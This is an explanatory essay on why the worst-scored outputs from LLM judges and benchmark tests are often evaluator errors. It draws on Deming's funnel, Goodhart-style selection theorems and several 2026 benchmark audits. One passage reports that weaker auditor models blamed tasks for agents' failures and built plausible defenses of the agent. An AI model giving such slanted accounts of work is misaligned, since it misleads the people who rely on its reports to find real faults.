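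These figures depend on the evaluator's two error rates staying the same. The rates could get worse, because teams tend to remove obvious failures first and the remaining ones may be harder to catch. But a reviewer who has marked a false failure as acceptable doesn't have to investigate the same output again.

Reliability can fall in the same way when scores are graded. If repairs halve the standard deviation of true severity from 1 point to 0.5, while the standard deviation of the error stays at 1, r falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Luck's share of the excess rises from 50% to 80%, although the evaluator is as accurate as before. A team that measured its evaluator's reliability on an early version of the system can't assume the figure still applies.

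### Deming's funnel

Acting on noise can waste effort, and it can also make a system worse. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician best known for his work on industrial quality, demonstrated this with a funnel. As the Deming Institute describes it, an operator drops marbles through the funnel onto a sheet of paper, trying to land them as close as possible to a target. The marbles scatter even when the aim is perfect.

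*The Funnel Experiment* (Singer and Ben-Gal, 2007) lists four rules that Deming considered. Under the first, the operator leaves the funnel over the target. Under the second, the operator measures each miss and moves the funnel by the same distance in the opposite direction, which doubles the variance of the landing points compared with the first rule.

Suppose the funnel starts over the target and a marble happens to land 3 cm to the right. The operator moves the funnel 3 cm to the left. Nothing was wrong with the aim before, so now it is off by 3 cm, and the next marble scatters around the wrong point. After every correction, the funnel is off by exactly the chance error of the last drop, in the opposite direction. The next landing point, measured from the target, is therefore

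new chance error − previous chance error

The two errors are unrelated and each has variance σ², so their difference has variance 2σ². Minitab's simulation guide, *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment*, gives the same figure. The typical miss therefore grows by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

Deming called such adjustments tampering. One of the Deming Institute's examples is adjusting a process whenever a result falls outside its requirements, which is close to editing a prompt whenever an output fails. For a stable process, Minitab advises changing the process itself, since moving the funnel after each drop only makes the results worse. With the marbles, changing the process might mean lowering the funnel so that they scatter less.

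Operators should sometimes react to a miss. If every miss came from bad aim, correcting the full distance would be right. If some of the variation comes from aim and some from chance, the best correction after one drop is r times the miss, where r is now the share of the variance in landing points that comes from aim. This is the regression formula again. The second rule corrects the full distance, which would be right if r were 1, but here r is 0.

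MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that the conditions in which control makes things worse are uncommon in continuous-process industries, where active control has worked very well for decades. In Singer and Ben-Gal's summary of his point, leaving the funnel alone is best only when the process is stationary, meaning its average and spread don't change over time.

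### Funnels, prompts and software

A prompt resembles the funnel because one setting affects every output. Suppose a judge wrongly fails a complete reply for being too short. The team tells the assistant to give more detail, all its replies get longer, and the judge fails one for being too long. The team then tells the assistant to be concise. The first prompt was fine, but the team has changed it twice, each time in response to a single case. A single case can change a prompt a great deal. In ProTeGi, a jailbreak-detection prompt became a test for child grooming after one missed message.

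In the funnel experiment, though, the marble really does miss and the operator measures the miss correctly, so the scatter corresponds to the system's own variation between runs, not to evaluator error. A false failure is like the marble hitting the target and the operator misreading the paper. Moving the funnel is still harmful then, because if the marbles always landed exactly below it, correcting for each misreading would cause misses where there had been none.

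Ordinary software is less like the funnel. If a program calculates the wrong delivery fee for one postcode, it will make the same mistake on every run. A programmer can correct that calculation without touching the others and then test it. A needless repair may also do no harm, as when a programmer adds a check for an error that never occurs. The doubled variance therefore can't be used to predict how much damage a needless repair does. That depends on how much other behavior the change affects, and rewording a prompt or retraining a model usually affects more than correcting one line of code.

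The funnel also starts over the target, whereas most AI systems have real defects, which remain if nobody changes the system. Developers can test a change and undo it before release, but an operator following Deming's second rule never checks whether a correction helped. However, rescoring only the cases that prompted the change is a poor test, because it would miss anything the change broke in other cases.

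Tampering is also more likely with a worst-first list than in a well-run factory. In statistical process control, the factory method that Deming promoted, operators adjust nothing until they see a result that chance is unlikely to explain, which may take a long time. But a list of the worst 20 cases always has 20 cases on it. If 1,000 outputs were equally good and their scores differed only through error, the worst 20 would still score an average of 2.4 standard deviations above the rest.

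## The view that the most extreme scores are evaluator malfunctions

On the third view, error makes up a growing share of the score as scores become more extreme. A team might be right to believe half the excess of a moderately bad score and almost none of the excess of the very worst ones. The cases at the top of the list can then be milder than cases further down. Discounting every score by the same proportion won't correct the ranking, because it leaves the order unchanged. The worst-scored case would still be the best one to repair if every score did need the same proportional discount.

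Garrabrant's basketball example shows the difference between regression to the mean and extreme evaluator error. A randomly chosen seven-foot man would probably play worse than his height suggests, but he is still likely to play better than a man of average height. The tallest man on record, who wore leg braces, was likely to play worse than either.

Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes for the extremal effect, one of which is that the rule relating scores to true severity changes partway up the scale. Suppose true severity is the score minus 1 for scores up to 8, and the score minus 6 above that. A score of 8 then means a severity of 7, but a score of 9 means a severity of only 3. A team that had checked its judge only on conversations scoring 8 or less would have no reason to suspect the change.

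A rule that is too simple for extreme cases can do the same damage. A judge might treat a long conversation as a bad sign, and usually be right, because customers who get poor answers keep asking. But the longest conversations may be ones where a customer pasted in an entire contract.

### A few very noisy scores

Even rare evaluator malfunctions can make the highest scores unreliable. Suppose true severity has a standard deviation of 1 point. The evaluator's error usually has a standard deviation of 1 point too, but in 2% of cases the evaluator malfunctions and the standard deviation is 5 points. Errors of both kinds are normally distributed with mean zero. When the evaluator works normally, we should expect half of a score's excess over the mean to be real. When it malfunctions, we should expect only 1/26 to be real, because the error has 25 times the variance of true severity.

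The team can't see which scores came from malfunctions, so the expected severity is a weighted average of the two. The last column of the table gives the estimate the team would get by applying one discount to every score, using the evaluator's overall reliability of 0.40.

| Score (points above average) | Chance of a malfunction | Expected true severity (points above average) | Estimate with one discount |
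|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 4% | 1.44 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.66 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 64% | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| 6 | 96% | 0.35 | 2.42 |

A case that scores 6 points above average is probably milder than one that scores 2 points above. The single discount lowers moderate scores slightly too much and the highest scores far too little.

Worst-first selection still does fairly well here. Among 1,000 cases, about 5 of the 20 worst-scored would be malfunctions, and the 20 would have an average true severity 1.4 points above the mean, compared with 1.7 if the evaluator never malfunctioned. Malfunctions account for 94% of scores more than 5 points above average, but only three or four of the 1,000 cases would score that high. A team that repairs only the three worst-scored cases would therefore probably waste nearly all its effort, while repairing 20 would waste some of it.

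### When error has the heavier tail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The paper is mainly about training language models to earn high scores from an imperfect evaluator, but one of its theorems covers plain selection, where only the cases that score at least t are kept. The theorem describes what happens to the average true value of those cases as t rises without limit.

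The answer depends on tails, meaning how quickly the chance of exceeding a value shrinks as the value grows. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In the terms used here, the theorem has four conditions:

- True severity D and evaluator error E are independent.
- D has a finite average.
- E is subexponential. As x grows, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than x approaches twice the chance that one error alone exceeds x. In other words, a huge total almost always comes from one huge error, and hardly ever from two large ones.
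- D has a sufficiently lighter tail than E. For some power p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(D > t) / P(E > t) falls to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions,

E[D | S ≥ t] → E[D]

where the E outside the brackets means "expected value". The worst-scored cases end up no more severe, on average, than cases picked at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of the error exceeding x points is 1/x³ for any x above 1. To score at least 10, an output with a true severity of 0 needs an error of at least 10, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000. An output with a true severity of 2 needs an error of at least 8, which has a chance of 1 in 512, so it is almost twice as likely to reach the threshold. If the threshold is 100 instead, the two outputs need errors of at least 100 and 98, and the more severe one is only 6% more likely to reach it. At extreme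 thresholds, a couple of points of true severity therefore barely affect which outputs qualify.

If the error is instead bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1 point, the output with a severity of 2 is about 80 million times as likely as the other to score at least 10, and that ratio grows as the threshold rises.

Very bad outputs could also reach a threshold of 100 without any evaluator error. But the fourth condition makes such outputs much rarer than errors of the same size, so they can't explain most of the high scores.

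Under these assumptions, the selected cases can't be milder on average than cases chosen at random, because the error is independent of severity and, for any given error, a higher score means a higher true severity. But they can be milder than the cases a lower threshold would select. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines a case where the true values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law (a heavy tail like the 1/x³ one above). As the threshold increases toward the limit, the average true value rises at first, then falls sharply back to where it started.

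With the 1/x³ tail, the average true severity falls because, among outputs that pass the threshold, the milder ones tend to score higher. An error known to exceed x exceeds it by x/2 on average. If the threshold is 10, outputs with a true severity of 0 that pass it have an average score of 15, while those with a true severity of 4 average 13. With exponential errors, the average overshoot is the same for every output, and the average true severity levels off instead of falling. With bell-shaped errors and bell-shaped true severities, it keeps rising.

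This effect can occur even when an evaluator is accurate overall. In the power-law example, the correlation between scores and true values across all cases is above 0.99. A rule of thumb from the analysis is that selecting a smaller share of cases than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is that correlation, can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. But the rule relies on approximations for small errors and makes no sense for most LLM judges. At any correlation below 0.71, the limit exceeds 100%, which would rule out any selection, even though selecting on a score with independent errors is never worse than picking at random.

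### When the worst scores deserve trust

Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose D and E are again independent, and the error's tail is so light that P(E > t + 1) / P(E > t) falls to zero as t grows. Normally distributed errors satisfy this condition, but exponential errors just fail it because their ratio is constant. If D has a finite average and no upper limit, then the expected true severity of cases scoring above t grows without limit as t rises, whatever the shape of D's tail.

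The worst scores are most trustworthy when true severity has a heavier tail than the evaluator's errors. In that case, if both follow power laws, the correlation between score and true severity among the highest-scored cases approaches 1, according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Suppose a team measures severity in dollars lost. Most of its assistant's mistakes cost a few dollars, but it occasionally sends $50,000 to the wrong account. If the evaluator's estimates are rarely off by more than $100, an estimated loss of $50,000 is almost certainly real and needs little downward adjustment.

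So the third view depends on whether gross evaluator errors are more common than outputs that are really that bad. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are models trained on human preferences to score text. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat were roughly bell-shaped, as were a smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens harder to classify. A search for inputs that Starling would overrate found no very large scores.

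This is some evidence that the errors in such models have light tails, since a heavy-tailed error would normally show up in the scores. But the experiments were about undeserved high rewards, and a team looking for failures is concerned with scores that are undeservedly low. Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts were skewed towards the low end. A reward model also outputs a number directly, so the tests couldn't reveal faults in software that has to collect a transcript, send it to a judge and extract a score from the reply.

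### Errors that depend on the output

Both theorems about selection assume that the error is unrelated to true severity, and Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They conclude that dependence between true values and errors doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. For heavy-tailed errors and light-tailed true values, they give an example in which pursuing the measure too far leads to worse results on the goal.

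Kwa and colleagues are more cautious. They warn that conditions that seem strong enough to guarantee good results often aren't. The worst scores can be useless even when the tails are light. Suppose true severity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The evaluator makes no errors on outputs more than 1 point from average, which are plainly good or plainly bad, but its errors on ordinary outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 1.8% of all outputs are ordinary ones that score at least 4 points above average, while only about 0.003% are truly that bad. The list of worst scores then consists almost entirely of ordinary outputs, even though the evaluator scores every disaster correctly. If it made errors of the same size on disasters, some of them would score even higher.

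Selecting the worst-scored outputs can even favor the best ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* describes a setting in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, yet stronger selection leads to infinitely bad results. This happens because the error has its heaviest tail where the true value is worst for the person selecting. For a team looking for failures, the equivalent would be an evaluator whose most extreme errors fall on good outputs. A judge with an input length limit could behave this way if unusually thorough replies exceeded the limit and were then marked as failures for being incomplete.

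Dependence between evaluator errors and real failures can also help. Long, complicated conversations are more likely to break an evaluator, and they probably contain more real failures. If so, a team that followed up on malfunctions would still be looking at cases that are worse than average.

### The worst band of a bounded scale

A threshold can't rise without limit when the scale stops at 10. Kwa and colleagues note that scores with a fixed maximum can't strictly have heavy tails, though they can look heavy-tailed within their range. Most LLM judges and test scripts use bounded scales, so for them the practical version of the theorem is about which cases fall in the worst score band.

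Suppose a team scores 10,000 cases from 0 to 10. In 100 of them, the software can't parse the judge's reply and records a 10, or the transcript was cut off and the judge sees an assistant that never answered. Another 20 outputs deserve a 10. The worst band then holds 120 cases, and

100 / 120 = 83%

of them are malfunctions. The evaluator malfunctioned in only 1% of cases, so a general check could easily miss the problem. A random sample of 50 cases would have a 60% chance of containing no malfunctions.

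These malfunctions occur regardless of what the assistant did, so the affected outputs should have about the same average true severity as other outputs. If that average is 2, the average for the whole band is (20 × 10 + 100 × 2) / 120, or about 3.3. Suppose another 200 cases score 9, three-quarters of them are real failures, and their average severity is 6. A team with time for 40 repairs would find about 7 real failures if it started with the worst scores, but about 30 if it chose cases from the band below.

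However, the 20 real failures in the worst band are the worst outputs the assistant produced, and ignoring all the 10s would miss them. If the team distrusts extreme scores, it is better to read those cases before repairing anything than to skip them. Reading them could quickly reveal what went wrong, because the 100 malfunctions may have only one or two causes. Once the team finds the parsing fault, it can remove every case the fault affected and keep the 20 real failures.

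The example also depends on what score a malfunction produces. When a program can't read the judge's reply, it may record a missing value, which adds nothing to the worst band, or a 0, which gives a possible failure a perfect score.

### Why averaging may not help

Scoring each case several times and averaging the results removes some malfunctions but not others. Suppose the software fails to parse 1% of replies at random. A case with one failure might get one 10 and two 2s, which average 4.7, so it drops out of the worst band. It would average 10 only if all three replies failed to parse, a one-in-a-million chance.

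The judge reads the same fragment of a cut-off transcript on every attempt and gives it a 10 each time, so its average is 10. Averaging can raise the share of malfunctions at the top, because it lowers the scores of real failures. Suppose all 100 malfunctions in the example repeat, and the judge gives each of the 20 terrible outputs a 10 only 80% of the time. If the team scores everything in the band five more times, only 6 or 7 of the 20 will get a 10 on every attempt. Malfunctions would then make up 94% of the cases that always score 10, up from 83%. The close agreement between attempts would also make the malfunctions look like the most certain failures on the list.

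### A plot that separates the two effects

A team can look for the extremal effect by sampling cases from every score band, including the worst, and having someone independently judge the same outputs from the full records without seeing the evaluator's scores. It can then plot the average independent judgement for each band against the original score.

In the bell-shaped model, regression to the mean produces a straight line that rises with slope r. If true severity has the heavier tail, the line may get steeper at the high end. The extremal effect produces a curve that rises through the moderate scores and bends back towards the average at the extreme. In the example above, the average would fall from 6 for cases scored 9 to 3.3 for cases scored 10. With 20 cases from the worst band, the standard error of its average would be roughly 0.7 points, so a drop of 2.7 points would be easy to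 detect.

The plot should show averages for separate bands. The 120 cases in the worst band would barely affect a straight line fitted to all 10,000 cases, and grouping all scores from 7 to 10 could hide the bend completely.

The worst scores can be wrong even if the line is straight. If the second judge reads the same cut-off transcripts, it will repeat the original mistakes and the line will keep rising. A slope below 1 can also appear when the original evaluator is perfect. A reviewer who avoids the ends of the scale will flatten the line. Rerunning the system and judging the new outputs will flatten it too, because some of the original failures won't recur. Random noise in the second judgement is less of a problem, because it scatters the points without changing the expected slope.

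The bend can also mislead. With only four or five cases in the top band, it may be due to chance. The reviewer, rather than the evaluator, may also be wrong. An automated check with access to the assistant's actions could correctly give a 10 to a conversation in which the assistant sent a card to the wrong address, while a reviewer who reads only the polite closing message sees nothing wrong. And if the evaluator gives any breach of privacy a 10 by rule while the reviewer considers most breaches minor, they disagree about standards, and the evaluator hasn't malfunctioned.

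Mixing different kinds of case can also bend the curve. In the earlier example, an assistant handles equal numbers of delivery questions, which its judge scores with a reliability of 0.8, and complaints, which the judge scores with a reliability of 0.3. Plotted separately, each kind gives a straight line. In the combined plot, expected severity rises by about 0.4 points as scores go from 1 to 2 points above average, but by only about 0.14 points for each of the next two points of score, because complaints make up a growing share of the high scores.

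The malfunctions, which made up 2% of the cases in the table, were also a second kind of case, with a reliability of 1/26. If the team could recognize them, it would again have two straight lines and would need only an ordinary discount for each. The extreme scores need special treatment only while the team can't tell which of them came from malfunctions.

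## How many of the worst-scored failures are real

To find out how many of the worst-scored failures are real, someone has to work out why the system failed each case. Several teams did this in 2026, and most found many evaluator faults. Their percentages aren't all comparable, because some audits count tasks with a faulty test, while others count correct answers that were marked as failures. These counts can differ because a test that rejects some correct answers usually rejects wrong ones too, so an agent can fail a faulty test with a wrong answer.

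### Coding problems that a model kept failing

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code. It passes if the changed code satisfies tests the model hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

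In 49 of the 82, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. One description mentions a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. According to OpenAI, models often fix the described bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

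Failures of that kind are clearly false. For most of the 82 problems, though, OpenAI reports on the tests and not on how often o3's rejected code was correct. If o3 got the described fix wrong in half of its failed attempts, half of those failures would be real even though the tests were faulty. OpenAI also had some interest in blaming the tests, since its own model had failed them.

OpenAI reports no similar review of the other 362 problems, so the audit can't show how much choosing often-failed problems raised the share with faulty tests. The often-failed problems would be about six times as likely to be faulty if 10% of the 362 had equally serious faults, but no more likely if 59% did. Solved problems can also have faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes it had apparently seen in training.

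OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives a rough comparison from a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Investigator agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of all tasks). Five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%).

Some of those tasks were broken because their tests were too lenient, which doesn't cause false failures. Lenient tests were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Excluding these tasks lowers the two figures to 23% and 25%, less than half the rate among the problems o3 often failed. But nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks, and the filter used failed attempts to determine which tasks to flag. SWE-bench Verified had also been cleaned up earlier,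 when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept 500. The comparison suggests that selecting on failure picks out faulty tests, but it doesn't show how strongly.

### Benchmark problems in all 74 tasks

Toolathlon is a benchmark of long tasks that agents carry out with everyday and professional software. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon, Yusen Hu (2026) tested whether agents could improve on Toolathlon by accumulating advice from earlier tasks, and found no consistent gain. To look for reasons, Hu built an automated workflow that examines a task's files and the records of agents' attempts, then writes a report. Hu applied it to 74 frequently failed tasks. All 74 reports described problems with the benchmark, and 35 also described agent faults that the evidence supported.

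An audit that forced a choice between agent and benchmark would have misdescribed those 35 tasks. The agent might still fail if developers fixed only its mistakes or only the faulty test. In the other 39 reports, the only supported problems were with the benchmark, and those problems may not have caused the failures.

A rate of 100% is also hard to interpret, because a workflow that found something wrong with every task, including sound ones, would give the same result. Only its reports on rarely failed tasks could rule that out. Hu warns that the 74 tasks don't provide an estimate of Toolathlon's overall defect rate.

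Selection can't have been very strict, either. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which analyzes three runs of every task by 22 models, says Toolathlon has 108 tasks, so the 74 tasks are 69% of the benchmark. If every report is right, at least 69% of all the tasks have some problem, and choosing frequently failed tasks can't have made problems more than about 1.5 times as common as in the whole benchmark. Failure was also common, with every run failing in 65% of the units that *Capable but Unreliable* analyzes, which are apparently combinations of one model and one task.

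### Whether an automated auditor can assign blame

*Verifying the Verifiers*, a paper by Jesse Hu, Shukla and Huang for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, examines how well language models can tell an agent's fault from a benchmark's. It compares automated verdicts with human ones on failed coding tasks, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Human annotators reached 0.93 with one another. The best of nine automated set-ups let a model run the code and tests itself, and it reached 0.83 with the humans.

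Weaker models erred in a consistent direction: they attributed the agent's failures to the task and constructed plausible defenses of what the agent had done. An auditor with this bias would inflate a count like the one for Toolathlon. A second listing of *Verifying the Verifiers* reports 158 annotated cases from two benchmarks, with defect rates that varied significantly between them, but doesn't give the rates.

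An auditor that correctly calls a task faulty may still have found the wrong fault. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tests models on faults that benchmark authors acknowledged when updating their tasks. An auditor built on GPT-5.4 identified the actual fault in 35% to 60% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Giving it credit for reporting any fault would have overstated its success by as much as 54 percentage points. Someone relying on its reports would often repair the wrong part of the test.

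Most research on failure attribution addresses the narrower question of which agent or step caused a failure. Reasoning models are also poor at this, with accuracy generally below 10% according to *AgenTracer*. *Who&When Pro* provides 12,326 failed runs for testing them. It creates each failure by replaying part of a successful run and then injecting an error, so it records exactly where the failure began. But this means the system is responsible for every failure, so a model can do well on the benchmark without considering that the evaluator might be wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) warns that judges may also score well on such benchmarks by picking up surface cues instead of checking steps against each other.

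### Failures flagged by language-model judges

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM judges to check its products' output for faults such as false claims, excessive praise and truncated replies. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges recorded 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second LLM re-examined all the failures and did not confirm 94% of them.

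The second model could also have been wrong, dismissing some real failures if it was too lenient or confirming some false ones if it shared the first judges' mistakes. Shared mistakes are a serious possibility. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges looked at 84 cases that another model had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 repeats were expected.

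In its second audit, MagicSchool ran 21 judges on 2,482 synthetic test cases and got 4,002 flags, since several judges could flag the same case. The team used fixed rules and human review to dismiss 99.4% of the flags, and kept 24 as real. It then changed some of the judge models, required many judges to fail a case several times before flagging it, and rewrote most of the rubrics. The revised judges raised only 88 flags. The team checked these by hand and found 43 real and 45 false, so the original judges had been missing real failures as well as raising false ones.

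The change from 0.6% real to 49% real isn't a clean measurement, because the two rounds used different review methods and the team had tuned the judges on the same cases. The paper is also inconsistent about 20 of the 88 flags, which were for incomplete answers. The main text counts them as false, but a note in the appendix counts them as real. If the note is right, 72% of the 88 flags were real. Still, no plausible correction would show that most of the original 4,002 flags were real.

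A vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's judge of factual accuracy, and the pass rate dropped from 97% to 11% in a day. The team concluded that only the measurement had changed, which means the upgrade caused roughly 86 of every 89 failures recorded after it.

In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) examined a system that turns questions into database queries and uses GPT-4o-mini as the final judge. Two of them relabelled 234 queries, drawn mainly from those the judge had flagged. They considered 192 acceptable, but the judge had flagged 148 of these. The judge's published error rates imply that it flagged 36 of the other 42, so only 36 of its 184 flags, or 20%, were real failures. An outside annotator who saw neither their labels nor any model's verdict agreed with them on 95.7% of the queries.

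The authors attributed two-thirds of the false flags to a single mistake. One database column contained the legitimate codes "E" and "z", but the judge treated only the grades A to D as valid. It faulted queries for including the other codes, even though the questions didn't require excluding them.

Based on a labelled random sample of 200 further queries, an estimated 9% of the system's accepted queries were bad. Although four out of five flags were false, a flagged query was still about twice as likely to be bad as an average one. Choosing the flagged queries therefore beat choosing at random, as the first view predicts, but a team that repaired all of them would have wasted most of its work.

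### Audits that found few false failures

False failures don't always dominate. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a test of judges in which some answers repeated a planted false claim and others avoided it. When a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the claim, the automatic labels counted this as a false alarm. Human reviewers looked at 25 of these apparent false alarms and found no genuine ones. In 22 cases the answer contained a different error, which the judge had correctly noticed. (With only 25 cases, the true rate of false alarms among them could still be as high as 12%.)

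*An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 50 failed runs on WebArena Verified, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. The auditors found no run in which a hidden fault in the test environment or in the evidence behind the score explained the failure. This finding is limited because the labels for 37 of the runs were too coarse to identify what had gone wrong, and another 4 runs had incomplete records.

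Some evaluators are usually right when they report an error. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examines the checks that ten command-line agents ran on their own solutions. When a check exposed an error, the error was real 93% of the time on average, and at least 85% for every agent. But these were first attempts at difficult tasks, where errors are presumably common. The share of flags that are real falls as a system improves, and MagicSchool's judges were looking for failures that had become rare.

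### Defect rates in sets not chosen for failure

If evaluator faults are at least as common in other tasks, a high fault rate among the worst-scored failures doesn't show that selection had an effect. *Veritas* (2026) reports tests of the official verifiers of several agent benchmarks, using deliberately flawed or unusual solutions. On Agents' Last Exam, the verifiers for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. On τ²-bench, a customer-support benchmark, the verifiers for 57 of 146 tasks couldn't reliably tell a correct solution from a near miss or from doing nothing. On DeepSWE, the verifiers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a reference solution with one piece removed.

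| Source | Cases | Chosen because they failed? | What the audit counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 SWE-bench Verified problems | Yes | Faulty tests or descriptions | 59% |
| Yusen Hu | 74 Toolathlon tasks | Yes | Benchmark problems of any kind | 100% |
| Rohlfs and colleagues | 4,002 flags on synthetic cases | Yes | False failures | 99% |
| Liu, Wu and Fang | 184 flagged database queries | Yes | False failures | 80% |
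| OpenAI | 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks | No | Broken tasks, some too lenient | 27–34% |
| *Veritas* | 334 tasks on three benchmarks | No | Faulty verifiers, mostly too lenient | 36% |

The rates are higher in the sets chosen for failure, as expected if selecting failures also selects evaluator errors. But the audits used different standards and found different kinds of faults. Most of the faults in *Veritas* let bad solutions pass, so they would rarely put a good output on a list of the worst-scored outputs. On a fourth benchmark, MCP-Atlas, the judge model rejected a correct paraphrase in 47 of 500 tasks, or 9%. This is closer to the background rate a team would need for comparison.

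Another background rate comes from BIRD, a public benchmark of database questions with reference queries written by experts. Liu, Wu and Fang had four LLM judges check the references for 106 financial questions, chosen regardless of whether systems had failed them. The judges flagged 65 references. Two of the authors found that 27 of these were wrong, 16 belonged to ambiguous questions and 22 were fine. An outside annotator confirmed 23 of the 27 errors, so at least 22% of the 106 references were probably wrong.

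Faults in a benchmark don't always change a score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) confirms seven defects in 34 simulated tools from four benchmarks. Two of the defects are in τ²-bench, but none of its reference solutions reaches either of them.

Judges also differ in the direction of their errors, so two judges with the same overall accuracy can produce very different lists of failures. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small models were wrong answers accepted as correct. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which concerns legal questions, the judge was too strict. It agreed with human evaluators 88.3% of the time but had a false-negative rate of 10.8%, mostly because it penalized correct details that were missing from the very short official answers it used for comparison.

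### Hard examples and wrong labels

People who train machine-learning models ran into this problem earlier. Training relies on a loss, a number that is high when a model gives little probability to an example's label. An example can have a high loss because it is hard or because someone labelled it wrongly, and you can't tell which from the loss alone.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. Their algorithm flagged examples for which a trained model predicted a different label with high confidence, and crowd workers then checked them. On average, the workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, compared with an estimated error rate of at least 3.3% across the full test sets. Strong disagreement with a model was therefore a good way to find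 bad labels, but about half the flagged examples had acceptable labels that the model had got wrong.

Discarding every high-loss example would remove hard cases that a model needs to learn from. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, built artificial datasets that varied difficulty and labelling errors separately. They found that most existing methods treated hard and mislabelled examples alike. They proposed a measure that removed mislabelled examples while keeping hard ones, and models trained on the filtered data were more accurate, including on datasets with naturally occurring label errors. Information beyond the loss can therefore help separate high-loss examples that are hard from those that are mislabelled, at least in part.

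The same confusion can affect reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the scores of its own attempts. Jesse Hu and colleagues warn that if a faulty test fails a good attempt, training will discourage the model from doing the right thing. A false failure may waste an afternoon for a developer editing a prompt, but a training run can repeat the mistake over thousands of attempts without anyone reading them.

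### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared the worst-scored, middling and random cases of a single production system under blind review. Liu, Wu and Fang come closest, with a flagged set and a random sample from one system. But their judge sorted queries into only three categories, so they had no finer ranking to test, and the two authors who did the main labelling had also assembled the flagged set.

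A study could take about 170 cases from each group, which would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% real failures in one group and 35% in another at the usual 5% significance level. Reviewers who didn't know a case's score or group would rate the output. They would separately record whether anything was wrong with the test, reference answer or rubric, because a case can have both a bad output and a faulty evaluation.

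Comparing the worst-scored cases with those with middling scores would test the third view. The randomly chosen cases would show how common bad outputs were overall, including those the evaluator had passed.

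## What happened when other fields treated their worst-scored cases

Hospitals, school systems and road agencies also use noisy measures to select their worst cases for treatment, and those cases usually improve afterwards. Researchers in all three fields have compared treated cases with similar untreated ones to estimate how much of the improvement the treatment caused. In the studies below, the estimates range from no detectable effect to a substantial share of the improvement.

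### Camden's most frequent patients

In the United States, 5% of people account for half of each year's health spending. The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers, in New Jersey, used daily hospital data to find such patients and gave them intensive help after they went home. The program became famous, and the federal government funded versions of it in other cities. The evidence for it was thin, consisting of a before-and-after analysis of 36 patients' spending and a study that matched 149 patients with similar people outside the program.

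*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested the program in a randomized trial of 800 hospital patients. All had at least two chronic conditions and at least one other hospital stay in the previous six months, and most also had problems such as addiction, homelessness or a lack of social support. Half received the program and half the usual care. Staff visited the treated patients at home 7.6 times on average, telephoned them and went with them to medical appointments.

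Within 180 days of leaving the hospital, 62.3% of the treated patients had been readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 6 percentage points in the program's favor to 7.6 points against it.

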